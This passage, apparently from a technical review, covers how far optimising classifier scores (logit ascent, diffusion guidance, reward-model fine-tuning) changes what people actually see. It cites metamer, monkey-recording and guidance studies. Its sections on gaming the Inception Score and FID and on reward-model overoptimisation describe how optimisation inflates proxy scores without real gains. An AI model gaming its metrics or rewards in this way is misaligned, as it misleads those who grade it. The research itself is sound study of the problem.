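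Feather and colleagues showed metamers from ten standard networks to about 20 people per experiment, who chose among 16 classes for each image. Metamers of early layers were easy to recognise because those layers retain most of the picture. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

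Adversarial training made the metamers of late layers easier to recognise in every network tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised these metamers less well than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers also helped with a standard network, but less than adversarial training did, so robust training does more than suppress grain.

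The researchers use overlapping sets to explain why adversarial training might help only in part. A network is robust around a photograph of a dog if it classifies as "dog" every picture that people can't tell apart from the photograph. The metamer test checks whether people see a dog in every picture that the network treats like the photograph. A network can pass the first test and fail the second if it classifies both every faintly altered dog and many meaningless patterns as "dog". Adversarial training penalises failures of the first test, but logit ascent depends on the second, because it searches through everything the network classifies as a dog.

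Across 26 standard and robust networks, robustness and the recognisability of metamers correlated at 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the difference between the two groups. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. The researchers also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust without adversarial training. The version that smoothed its signals before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with a fixed imitation of early visual cortex. Something about adversarial training evidently makes metamers more recognisable, but a network's measured robustness is a poor guide to how much.

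When people failed to recognise the metamers made from a given layer of one network, other networks tended to fail too, and the relationship was strong across 219 such layers. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network. Held-out networks matched people better here than in the study by Dujmović and his co-authors, whose viewers tended to reject labels that nearly all of ten networks agreed on. The two findings are compatible. Dujmović's group chose pictures because many networks agreed on them, so that agreement was not independent evidence of what people would see. Each metamer was made using only one network, so the other networks could still provide independent evidence.

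*Stretch-and-Squeeze*, a method from Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching beyond the obvious*, comes closer to logit ascent because it can hold a class's logit fixed instead of a whole layer. It begins with a picture $x^\star$ that an evolutionary search has found to give the class a very high logit. It then looks for pictures that are as different as possible from $x^\star$ at some earlier layer $\kappa$ while the logit changes as little as possible:

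$$\text{maximise }\lVert a_\kappa(x)-a_\kappa(x^\star)\rVert\quad\text{and minimise }\lvert z_t(x)-z_t(x^\star)\rvert$$

The search runs inside an image generator, again without gradients. When Tausani and colleagues measured the difference in pixels, the pictures changed mostly in brightness and contrast, but texture and pose changed when they measured it at middle and deep layers of the network.

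Twenty-five people tried to identify the pictures generated from a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one, choosing from 12 classes. The robust network had been trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the kind that has worked best for steering people. Its pictures were easier to recognise than the standard network's when the difference was in pixels. This advantage shrank as the difference moved to deeper layers, with the robust network's pictures becoming harder to recognise and the standard network's becoming easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training aligns a network with people at the level of pixels, but doesn't make its more abstract invariances easier to interpret.

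For logit ascent, this means that two pictures can get similar "dog" logits from a good robust network even though people recognise the dog in only one. The logits matched only loosely, however: with the robust network and differences measured in pixels, the logit was on average 34% lower than for $x^\star$. The generator also keeps the pictures fairly natural, which may make the two networks look more alike than they would if the search could change pixels freely.

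### Recording from neurons instead of asking viewers

A viewer asked to name an animal tells us only which class they chose. Electrodes in a monkey's brain measure neural activity, which can rise or fall by small amounts, much as a logit does. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects.

The experiments take two days. On the first, the researchers record how sites in the monkey's brain respond to hundreds of natural images (a site usually picks up several neighbouring neurons). Overnight, they fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ so that a weighted total of a network's activity predicts each site's response:

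$$\hat r(x)=\mathbf{w}^\top a_\ell(x)$$

The neuron's predicted response $\hat r$ is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, as a logit is, so changing an image to raise $\hat r$ is the same procedure as changing it to raise a class score. On the second day the monkey sees the altered images, and the researchers compare the neuron's real responses with the predicted ones.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the activity of chosen neural sites by altering photographs only slightly, while leaving nearby sites unchanged. They ran six experiments with three monkeys and split each measured change into the part along the intended direction and the part at right angles to it, which is the side effect.

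In one example, a site fired 54 to 294 times a second in response to the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Across a wider set of goals, the typical change in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response. That was about two and a half times the side effect on a single image. It was about five times the side effect after averaging over images, because side effects varied between photographs and partly cancelled. The network predicted fairly well which goals would be easier to reach, but overestimated the size and precision of the effect.

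The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, so a change that people barely notice can push neurons in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their usual range. Recordings are therefore a sensitive test of whether following a network's gradient affects a primate's visual system, but a strong neural response isn't evidence that anyone would see more of an object.

Reznik and colleagues list that experiment among the successes of adversarially trained networks, but it had no standard network for comparison. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. They recorded from two monkeys, in parts of IT that respond to faces, and fitted both networks to the responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted the neurons' responses to new photographs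 about equally well. For each of the five most reliable sites, the researchers used each network to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs. The versions were meant to produce responses in even steps from well below the site's original response to well above it.

| Correlation between intended and measured response | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
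| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

So two networks with nearly the same score on photographs differed greatly in how well they guided changes to them. The standard network's images still had some effect, much as viewers in forced-choice tests slightly prefer images altered with standard networks. Prince and colleagues also made controversial images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual firing.

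The images suggest why. In an earlier report on the project, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the robust network's changes strengthened face-like contours, while the standard network's changes mostly altered texture, such as fur-like patterns.

Five sites per monkey and one network of each kind are limited evidence for a general claim, but the project has since grown. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten networks with recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas in five monkeys. Apart from AlexNet, most networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well. Images from an adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, so the advantage isn't limited to one network design.

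Two related studies found similar hidden differences elsewhere. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared networks fitted to human brain scans. Networks that predicted the scans almost equally well differed widely in how far a faint change to an image could shift their predictions, and a change that shifted one standard network's prediction often had little effect on another's. When two networks differ in which faint change has the most effect, at most one can be correct, so this result counts against standard networks even without new scans.

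Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, studied hearing. They synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted different brain responses, then played them to people in a scanner. The robust network predicted the responses substantially better in every region of auditory cortex tested, a difference that did not appear at all with natural sounds. One network clearly did better here, unlike in the comparisons between robust image classifiers, because only one of the two was robust.

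### Why a good predictor can be a poor guide

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the gap with a linear model. Suppose a neuron's true response to an image with features $\mathbf{x}$ is $\mathbf{w}_*^\top\mathbf{x}$, and the fitted weights are $\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{w}_*+\mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is an error. If the features vary across natural images with covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared error of the predictions is

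$$\mathbf{e}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{e}$$

An error therefore costs almost nothing if it concerns a feature that hardly varies in natural images. But ascent moves the image along $\mathbf{w}$ itself, and the share of the predicted gain that the real neuron delivers is

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_*^\top\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}$$

in which $\Sigma$ doesn't appear at all.

Suppose images have two features. The coarse one, such as the outline of a face, has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs, and the fine one, such as a faint grain, has a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron responds only to the coarse feature, with a weight of 1. The fitted model gets that weight right but also puts a weight of 3 on the grain. Its errors on photographs have a variance of $3^2\times0.1^2=0.09$, compared with 100 for the neuron's response, so it explains 99.9% of the variation. But when the model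 guides gradient ascent, most of the change to the image goes into the grain, and the neuron's response rises by only $1/(1^2+3^2)$, or 10%, of the predicted gain.

Such an error is easy to make because, with a fixed number of photographs and fixed recording noise, the uncertainty of a fitted weight is inversely proportional to how much its feature varies. The grain's weight is therefore 100 times as uncertain as the outline's. Penalties on large weights, which these studies used, reduce such errors. But they act on the weights given to the network's internal activity, so they can do little about grain that earlier layers have already amplified. Adversarial training changes those layers, which would explain why it improves control so much while leaving prediction about the same.

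Wang and colleagues report that some networks whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which images from other networks will succeed. The model also accounts for this result. In the example, if a better network strengthens the outline by 5 and leaves the grain alone, the flawed model correctly predicts a rise of 5, even though it would never have produced that image itself.

This simplified theory comes from a conference abstract, and real networks are not linear, but its logic carries over to classifiers. Logit ascent is an attempt at control, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs measures only prediction. This is why two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ so much in the share of a score gain that people see.

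### Shared directions without shared boundaries

Robust networks draw the line between lion and race car in very different places from people, yet they can be used to change a photograph of a dog so that people see a cat. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose that people call a picture "cat" when some quantity $h$ is above zero. One robust network does so when $h+n_1$ is above zero, and another when $h+n_2$ is, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unrelated patterns that people don't use.

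Ascent on the first network raises $h$ and $n_1$ equally. Half of the rise in the score therefore means nothing to people, but $h$ keeps rising, and eventually viewers see a cat. A search for disagreement must make $h+n_1$ positive and $h+n_2$ negative. The shortest way to do that from a neutral picture is to raise $n_1$, lower $n_2$ and leave $h$, the part the networks share with people, unchanged. Viewers then answer according to whatever value $h$ happens to have, so they agree with one another and match each network about half the time. A third network, which uses $h+n_3$, matches viewers more often than chance because the search did not change $n_3$. Reznik and colleagues found all three of these results.

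In their results, two uninvolved networks agreed with each other on 67.2% of the pictures, but they should have agreed on only about 60% if $h$ were all they shared. That estimate comes from the agreement between people (81.3%) and between people and uninvolved networks (67.3%). It assumes the quantities follow bell curves, in which case two scores with correlation $\rho$ fall on the same side of zero with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that robust networks also share some features that people don't use. A held-out robust network would then fail to detect part of the exploitation of another.

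The two kinds of experiment also covered different pictures. Steering began with photographs and stayed within a stated distance of them, while the generator could produce pictures far from any photograph. Adversarial training only constrains a network's answers close to photographs, so it never determined where the boundaries should lie farther away. For that reason, Reznik and colleagues see no failure of robustness in their results. But steering at a budget of 30 also went well beyond the distances used in training, so distance can't be the whole explanation, and the goal of the search must matter too.

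Finally, the networks were trained differently. All those in the 2026 experiment had trained against ℓ∞ changes, and such networks also worked less well for steering people than ones trained against ℓ2 changes. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for other kinds of robustness. An ℓ2-trained ImageNet classifier might have won more of its contests, but the stretched pictures from such a network suggest that it would still have lost many.

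## Classifier scores used to steer and grade image generators

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of perhaps 250 steps until a picture is left. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol proposed *classifier guidance*, which also changes the picture slightly at every step to raise a classifier's score for a chosen class, in order to steer the picture towards that class. Researchers usually grade the finished pictures with numbers calculated from another classifier. Classifiers can therefore both steer and grade a generator without anyone checking what the pictures look like to people.

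### The guided step

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *GradCheck*, write the guided step as

$$\mu_k'=\mu_k+s\,\Sigma_k\,\nabla_{x_k}\log p(y\mid x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the unfinished picture at step $k$. The generator's own next step is a random draw centred on $\mu_k$ with variance $\Sigma_k$. The gradient points in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for class $y$, and the scale $s$ sets how far guidance shifts the centre that way. At $s=0$ the classifier has no influence.

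The generator has learned which pictures are common, so it supplies $\log p(x)$, the term that plain ascent lacks. With an exact classifier and $s=1$, guidance would therefore produce ordinary pictures of the class. A larger scale aims, roughly, at the distribution

$$\tilde p(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$$

which favours pictures that are easy to classify over pictures that are merely typical. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, illustrate this with three bell-shaped clusters of points, one for each class. As guidance gets stronger, each cluster moves away from the others and most of it contracts into a smaller region. For photographs, that would mean fewer dogs that could pass for wolves and less variety among the rest.

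Many of these generators also take the class as an input, so they can produce an image of a dog without a classifier. In those cases, the classifier accounts only for the difference between the guided and unguided images.

Guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability rather than the logit, so a term shared by all the logits cancels out. As the probability approaches 1, that gradient shrinks and guidance changes the image less. Unlike in plain ascent, the classifier has to work on noisy, half-finished pictures, so researchers normally train it on noisy photographs. As the earlier worked example showed, such noise shifts a classifier's weight from faint features towards visible ones. This already puts a typical guidance classifier somewhere between a standard network and a robust one.

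### How the Inception Score and FID work

The two usual grades both use Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The Inception Score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\Big)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $y$ on a generated picture $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of that probability over all the generated pictures. If the network gives every picture the same answer, the score is 1. With 1,000 classes it can reach 1,000, which requires complete confidence about every picture and an equal number of pictures in each class.

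The Inception Score formula doesn't use real photographs. In 2018, Barratt and Sharma optimised images to a near-perfect score, although the images did not look realistic. A set of 1,000 fooling images, one for each class, would score about 998 if Inception gave each of them 99.99% confidence, the level that Nguyen and colleagues reached on another network. Having only one picture of each class would not lower the score, because it doesn't measure variety within a class.

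The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does use real photographs. It compares the network's internal activity on the two sets of pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m_r$ and $m_g$ are the average activity on real and generated pictures, and $C_r$ and $C_g$ are the covariances, which describe how the activity varies from picture to picture. A generator that draws the same perfect dog every time gets a poor FID, because its pictures vary too little.

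FID is harder to game with meaningless images that a classifier labels confidently. But metamers like those of Feather and colleagues, if made for the Inception network, could in principle still get an excellent FID while looking like noise to people.

### Ho and Salimans's question

Ho and Salimans observed that guiding sampling with a classifier's gradient can be seen as an adversarial attack on that classifier. They asked whether guidance improves the Inception Score and FID simply because it is adversarial against classifiers like the one used to compute those scores. The classifier that guides sampling is a different network from the one used for scoring, but changes that fool one network often fool another trained on similar photographs.

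Their answer was to look for the same improvement without a classifier. They trained a diffusion model on labelled pictures but dropped the label at random, so that one network learned to work both with and without it. Dropping 10% or 20% of the labels worked better than dropping half. At each step the network makes one estimate of the noise with the label, $\epsilon(x_k,y)$, and one without it, $\epsilon(x_k)$. *Classifier-free guidance* combines them:

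$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_k,y)-w\,\epsilon(x_k)$$

The result is the labelled estimate plus $w$ times the labelled estimate minus the unlabelled one, $w(\text{labelled} - \text{unlabelled})$. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images of 128×128 pixels at each of many values of $w$.

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
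| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both the FID and the Inception Score. Past a strength of about 0.3, the FID got worse while the Inception Score kept rising. At a strength of 1, the FID was worse than with no guidance, though the Inception Score was 3.6 times as high. Ho and Salimans judged by eye that stronger guidance kept improving individual pictures but reduced their variety, and they noted that strong guidance produced saturated colours. They did not ask other people to rate the pictures.

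The experiment shows that both grades can improve a great deal without any classifier gradient. This makes it plausible that classifier guidance also works mainly by producing clearer, more typical pictures. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the table would show the same results if part of the gain from classifier guidance came from grain that the Inception network responds to.

Classifier-free guidance also relies on a classifier, one implied by the generator. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the generator's noise estimates with and without the class label approximates that classifier's gradient. Ganz and colleagues used the same difference as a target when training classifiers to have legible gradients. Ho and Salimans correctly note that the two estimates come from an unconstrained network, so their difference is generally not the exact gradient of any classifier. But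 an approximate gradient could still be enough to exploit the implied classifier, and evolutionary search has produced fooling images with no gradient at all. A better reason to trust classifier-free guidance is that the network was trained to remove noise rather than to tell classes apart, so faint patterns that help predict labels are probably much less useful for its task.

### A robust guide, and what people preferred

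If an ordinary classifier's gradient contains grain, a robust classifier should guide the generator better. Kawar, Ganz and Elad tested this in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They trained Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier design on noisy photographs to which they had also added adversarial changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, because a full attack on top of heavy noise would have overwhelmed it early in training.

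One reason they give for distrusting ordinary guides is Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that one can change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss. But that proof relies on a term shared by all the logits, and such a term doesn't affect guidance. Their stronger argument is that training labels are all-or-nothing, so training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 on every photograph. Nothing ensures that the probabilities change from one picture to the next as the true ones would.

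They ran the same generator with each guide and with no guide. The generator already took the class as an input. Besides FID, they report *precision*, the fraction of generated pictures that fall within the region real pictures occupy, and *recall*, the fraction of real pictures that fall within the region generated pictures occupy.

| Guide | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
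| Ordinary, trained on noisy photographs | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The ordinary guide achieved about 96% of the robust guide's improvement in FID over no guidance, so adversarial training added little by this measure. The differences were smaller still on CIFAR-10, where the best FID was 7.58 with the robust guide, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 with none.

The researchers also tested the guides with human viewers, generating one picture with each guide from the same random seed for each of 200 classes. Viewers saw each pair with the class name and chose the picture that was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", or answered that the two were the same. Across 5,018 answers, they chose the robust guide's picture 40.4% of the time, the ordinary guide's 32.4%, and "same" about 27%. When they chose one picture over the other, they chose the robust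 guide's about 55% of the time. The robust guide's picture won the majority in 61.5% of pairs, and the ordinary guide's in 31.5%.

This preference is real but modest, and its cause is uncertain. Each guide ran at the scale that gave it the best FID, 1 for the robust guide and 0.5 for the ordinary one. The higher scale could explain part of the preference, because stronger guidance tends to produce clearer pictures with any guide. At the same scale of 1, the robust guide had slightly higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53), so the scale probably doesn't explain everything. The researchers did not repeat the survey at equal scales. They also did not have viewers compare guided pictures with unguided ones, which would show whether raising the classifier's score had improved the pictures for people.

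The difference between the two guide classifiers was easier to see without the generator. The researchers used plain gradient ascent to alter photographs towards other classes, with an ℓ2 limit of 100 on the change to each one. The robust classifier's pictures looked more like their target classes and had less grain. A generator probably hides much of this difference, since each of its steps removes whatever looks like noise.

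*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* also argues that a robust classifier's gradients can't adversarially inflate the scores used to grade the images. This claim is too strong, because Santurkar and colleagues' robust network seems to have inflated the Inception Score of its pictures.

Adversarial training made a clearer difference in a related method. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) used a flow model, a generator that moves noise along a smooth path to a picture. They trained a classifier to tell points on the generator's own paths from points on paths traced backwards from real photographs, then used its gradient to nudge unfinished pictures towards the photographs' paths. On CIFAR-10 this improved the FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections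 did not reliably help. A corrector that used no classifier did slightly better, at 3.37. The classifier judged whether a point lay on a path to a real photograph, not which object it showed, and the study measured results with FID, without human ratings.

### Accuracy measured by the guiding classifier

Vaeth and colleagues wanted classes that no one would dispute, so they made pictures of four kinds of sports ball, each at a random position, size and angle on a white background. They trained two classifiers of the same design, one on clean pictures and one on noisy pictures. They call the second "robust", but it had no adversarial training. The classifier trained on clean pictures got 99.2% of clean pictures right but only 26.7% of noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

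They then used each classifier to guide a generator, made 64 pictures per setting, and measured accuracy as the share of pictures that the same classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Guide | Accuracy according to the guide | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy pictures | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Trained on clean pictures | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Clean, shown an estimate of the finished picture | 39.1% | 103.3 |
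| Clean, shown the estimate, with smoothed gradients | 85.9% | 24.3 |

When the classifier that steered the pictures also grades them, its accuracy can't reveal exploitation, because a picture that exploits the classifier counts as a success. High accuracies in the table are therefore weak evidence. The low one is informative because it means the classifier trained on clean pictures rejected most of the pictures it had steered, so following its gradients had not exploited it. The gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one step to the next, and the steps largely cancelled.

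The last row shows how to repair such a guide. At each step, the researchers gave it the generator's current guess at the finished picture instead of the noisy picture, and averaged its gradients over successive steps. The low FID suggests that the pictures came to resemble the right ball, because the comparison set contained only real pictures of the intended class. But 64 pictures are far too few for a reliable FID, so small differences, such as 24.3 versus 26.6, mean little.

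### Stronger guidance and a held-out judge

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used guidance to fool classifiers deliberately. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, for one class, such as a tiger, while using a classifier's gradient to push the image towards another, such as toilet paper. They also added some guidance from a text prompt that named both classes. They rescaled every classifier gradient to the same length, so the guidance did not weaken as it normally does when the classifier becomes confident.

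In one test, they increased the strength of the guidance from a ResNet-50 and ran the resulting images through classifiers that had not been used to generate them. These included ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, and ViT-H, a large vision transformer.

| Guidance strength | Errors by the guide | Errors by ResNet-152 | Errors by ViT-H | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 34% | 32% | 233.5 |
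| 50 | 62% | 46% | 36% | 242.4 |
| 100 | 86% | 54% | 36% | 266.5 |
| 200 | 96% | 76% | 46% | 319.0 |

As guidance grew stronger, the guide's error rate rose by 58 percentage points, ResNet-152's by 42 and ViT-H's by 14. Much of what raised the guide's error rate therefore had little effect on ViT-H, the judge least like it, as we would expect if the generator were exploiting the guide. A judge from the guide's own family would have shown much less of this difference.

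Each row covers only 50 pictures, so the 14-point rise for ViT-H could be due to chance. Any wrong answer counts as an error, not only the class the guidance aimed at. The worsening FID suggests that strong guidance damaged the pictures, and damage alone could make ViT-H err more often. The table has no row without guidance, so some of the errors at strength 20 may come from pictures Stable Diffusion would have drawn badly anyway.

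A held-out classifier's answer can also change because the target class has appeared in the picture. When Collins and colleagues raised the weight of the prompt naming both classes from zero to one half, ViT-H's error rate rose from 32.6% to 53.7%. But some pictures at the higher weights showed both objects or only the target, and people would accept a changed answer for those pictures.

The main experiments used a low weight of 0.2. To check the result, 22 people each judged 60 pictures made with the ResNet-50 guide. They reported seeing the original class 91% of the time, the target class 7% and neither 2%. The guide misclassified at least 96.9% of the pictures made with these settings, so for nearly all of them the guidance changed the network's answer without changing people's. Because people could choose only among three answers, the test would have missed faint traces of the target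 class, which the method aims to add.

This is a harsher test than ordinary guidance because the prompt specified a tiger while the classifier's score steered the image towards toilet paper. The easiest way to meet both targets was an image that looked like a tiger but that the classifier labelled as toilet paper. In ordinary guidance, the generator and the classifier have the same target class, so the generator is already drawing the right animal, and visible and invisible changes can both raise the score. The error rates above therefore don't measure how much exploitation occurs in normal use.

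### Training a generator against a learned reward

Guidance leaves the generator's weights alone. Developers can also retrain a generator so that its pictures score well, and for text-to-image models the score often comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two pictures people prefer. A common objective is

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\Vert\,p_0\big)$$

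where $r$ is the reward, $p_0$ is the original generator and $p$ the retrained one. The second term measures how far the retrained generator has moved from the original, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is

$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, this is the distribution that guidance targets, with $s=1/\beta$. Lowering the penalty is then equivalent to increasing the guidance, and the same question arises about what the gain in classifier score consists of.

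Suppose the reward equals how much people actually like a picture, $h$, plus an error, $n$, and that among the original generator's pictures these are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. Training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ then raises the average of $h$ by $\sigma_h^2/\beta$ and the average of $n$ by $\sigma_n^2/\beta$. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in average reward is a gain in how much people like the pictures. The average of $h$ also keeps rising as the penalty is weakened, however small it becomes.

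In this model, human preference never stops following the reward. It could stop only if the bell-curve assumption failed, most likely because training had led the generator to make pictures unlike any that people compared to train the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar effect in language models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model's scores first rose and then fell as optimisation against a smaller one continued. The turning point depends on the particular reward model and generator, so for pictures it can't be predicted from theory.

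FID follows the same pattern under classifier-free guidance. It was best at a strength ($w$) of about 0.3, while the Inception Score kept rising at higher strengths. But people's preferences may peak at a different strength. FID penalises a loss of variety, which someone comparing two pictures of a dog can't see, so that person may well prefer the clearer, more typical dog produced at a much higher strength. Collins and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion at a setting equivalent to a $w$ of 6.5. A reward model trained on choices between two pictures doesn't measure variety either, so preserving it depends on the penalty for moving away from the original generator.

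## How to measure what share of a logit gain people can see

Ascent on a robust network's logit raised people's accuracy from 75% to 84%, so part of the rise in the logit must have helped them. But nine points could still be a small improvement for such a rise. To judge this, an experimenter can measure how much people's accuracy normally improves as the logit increases across unaltered photographs, provided that the logit correlates with people's judgements of them.

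### Do scores follow typicality in ordinary photographs?

People find a golden retriever a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua, and psychologists call this graded judgement *typicality*. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, tested whether classifiers' scores follow it. They collected 16 photographs of each of eight kinds of object, such as bananas, pillows and teapots, and asked 30 people how well each photograph fitted their idea of the category. They then compared the average ratings with the scores of three standard ImageNet networks that had not trained on these photographs.

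The rank correlation between ratings and logits, which is 1 when both put the pictures in the same order, averaged 0.65 to 0.69 across the eight categories. For probabilities, it averaged 0.63 to 0.67. Ratings from one half of the raters correlated at 0.92 with ratings from the other half, so the networks fell well short of what was possible. An older classifier built on simple local features reached 0.28. Lake and his co-authors picked the photographs to vary as widely as possible, which tends to raise such correlations.

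The correlations behind these averages varied widely by category. With probabilities, they were 0.73 to 0.82 for bananas but only 0.07 to 0.38 for teapots. One network rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as the clean yellow bananas that people preferred. It also rated decorative couch pillows above bed pillows, perhaps because ImageNet contains few bed pillows.

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used a harder test. They used existing data for 785 categories, in which about 30 people had picked the most and least typical of five photographs. They built 15 models from five vision transformers and measured how often each model predicted both picks. The best model did so 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 32.75% when predicting one person's picks from other people's.

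That model scored a picture by its closeness to the average example of the category. Another type of model scored it as a logit does, by its position along a direction that separates the category from others. Models of this type were the best classifiers but not necessarily the best predictors of typicality. A picture can lie far along such a direction without being close to any real example. The evidence for this difference is weak, though, since no model was significantly better than all the others.

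Both studies used standard networks, where ascent has little visible effect. A good correlation on photographs therefore provides only a scale for measuring the result of ascent.

### A ratio of human gain to logit gain

The ratio proposed here, $r$, is not an established measure. It compares what a logit gain from ascent is worth to people with what the same difference is worth between ordinary photographs. Let $p$ be the rate at which people give the right answer for a picture, and let $h=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the human log-odds. On unaltered photographs, an experimenter fits

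$$h(x)=\alpha+\beta\,m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the logit of the correct class and $\beta$ is the human log-odds gained per unit of logit. If ascent then raises the logit by $\Delta m$ and the human log-odds by $\Delta h$, the ratio is

$$r=\frac{\Delta h}{\beta\,\Delta m}$$

If $r$ is near 1, the gain helps people recognise the class about as much as an equal logit difference between two ordinary photographs. If it is near 0, ascent has raised the logit without making the class much easier for people to recognise. If it is negative, people found the picture harder to recognise. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if ascent works mainly by erasing a buffalo behind an antelope that people had found confusing.

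For the animal photographs of Talbot and colleagues, the human gain is

$$\Delta h=\log\frac{0.84}{0.16}-\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx0.56$$

They report how well the logit predicts people's answers, but not the slope or the average logit gain. With an illustrative slope of 0.15 and logit gain of 10, $r=0.56/1.5\approx0.37$. Each unit of logit gained by ascent would then shift people's answers a little over a third as much as a natural one.

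The published AUC of 0.711 gives a rough check on the slope. If the logits for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, this AUC implies that their means are $0.79s$ apart and the slope is $0.79/s$. Talbot and colleagues plot the logits on an axis marked from 0 to 20. If $s$ is between 3 and 5, the slope is between about 0.16 and 0.26, and a logit gain of 10 gives an $r$ of roughly 0.2 to 0.35. The size of the logit gain affects $r$ more than the slope does. If the gain was only 4, a slope of 0.15 would give an $r$ of about 0.9.

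The ratio $r$ measures exploitation, meaning how much less informative the score becomes under optimisation, rather than the share of the gain that people can see. In the earlier worked example, the snout supplied 14% of the gain under ℓ2 ascent and 14% of the natural differences in score between dogs, so $r$ is 1 even though 86% of the gain is invisible. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the snout's share of the gain was 0.4%, so $r$ is about 0.03. Converting $r$ into an absolute share would require knowing how much of the natural variation in the logit people can see, and logits and human answers have no common unit for measuring that.

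The ratio has the advantage of depending less on how hard the task is. If longer viewing halves the noise in people's impressions, it roughly doubles both $\beta$ and $\Delta h$, so $r$ stays about the same. The same reduction in noise could change a measured rise in accuracy or a preference rate such as 52%.

### Naming the animal or choosing the better example

Talbot and his co-authors measured whether people could name the animal, which is related to typicality but not the same. People recognise a hairless Chihuahua as a dog without finding it typical. To measure typicality in log-odds, an experimenter can show two pictures and ask which is the better example of a dog. A standard model of such choices is

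$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_A-h_B)}}$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ now stand for how doglike people find each picture. Pairs of unaltered photographs give the slope $\beta$.

To measure $\Delta h$, the altered photograph and its original should each be shown beside the same set of other dogs, in separate trials, so that the noise is similar throughout. Showing the two beside each other would inflate $r$. They differ only in the alteration, so people can compare them much more consistently than they can compare a beagle with a poodle, and the slope comes from pairs like the beagle and the poodle.

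### What distorts the ratio

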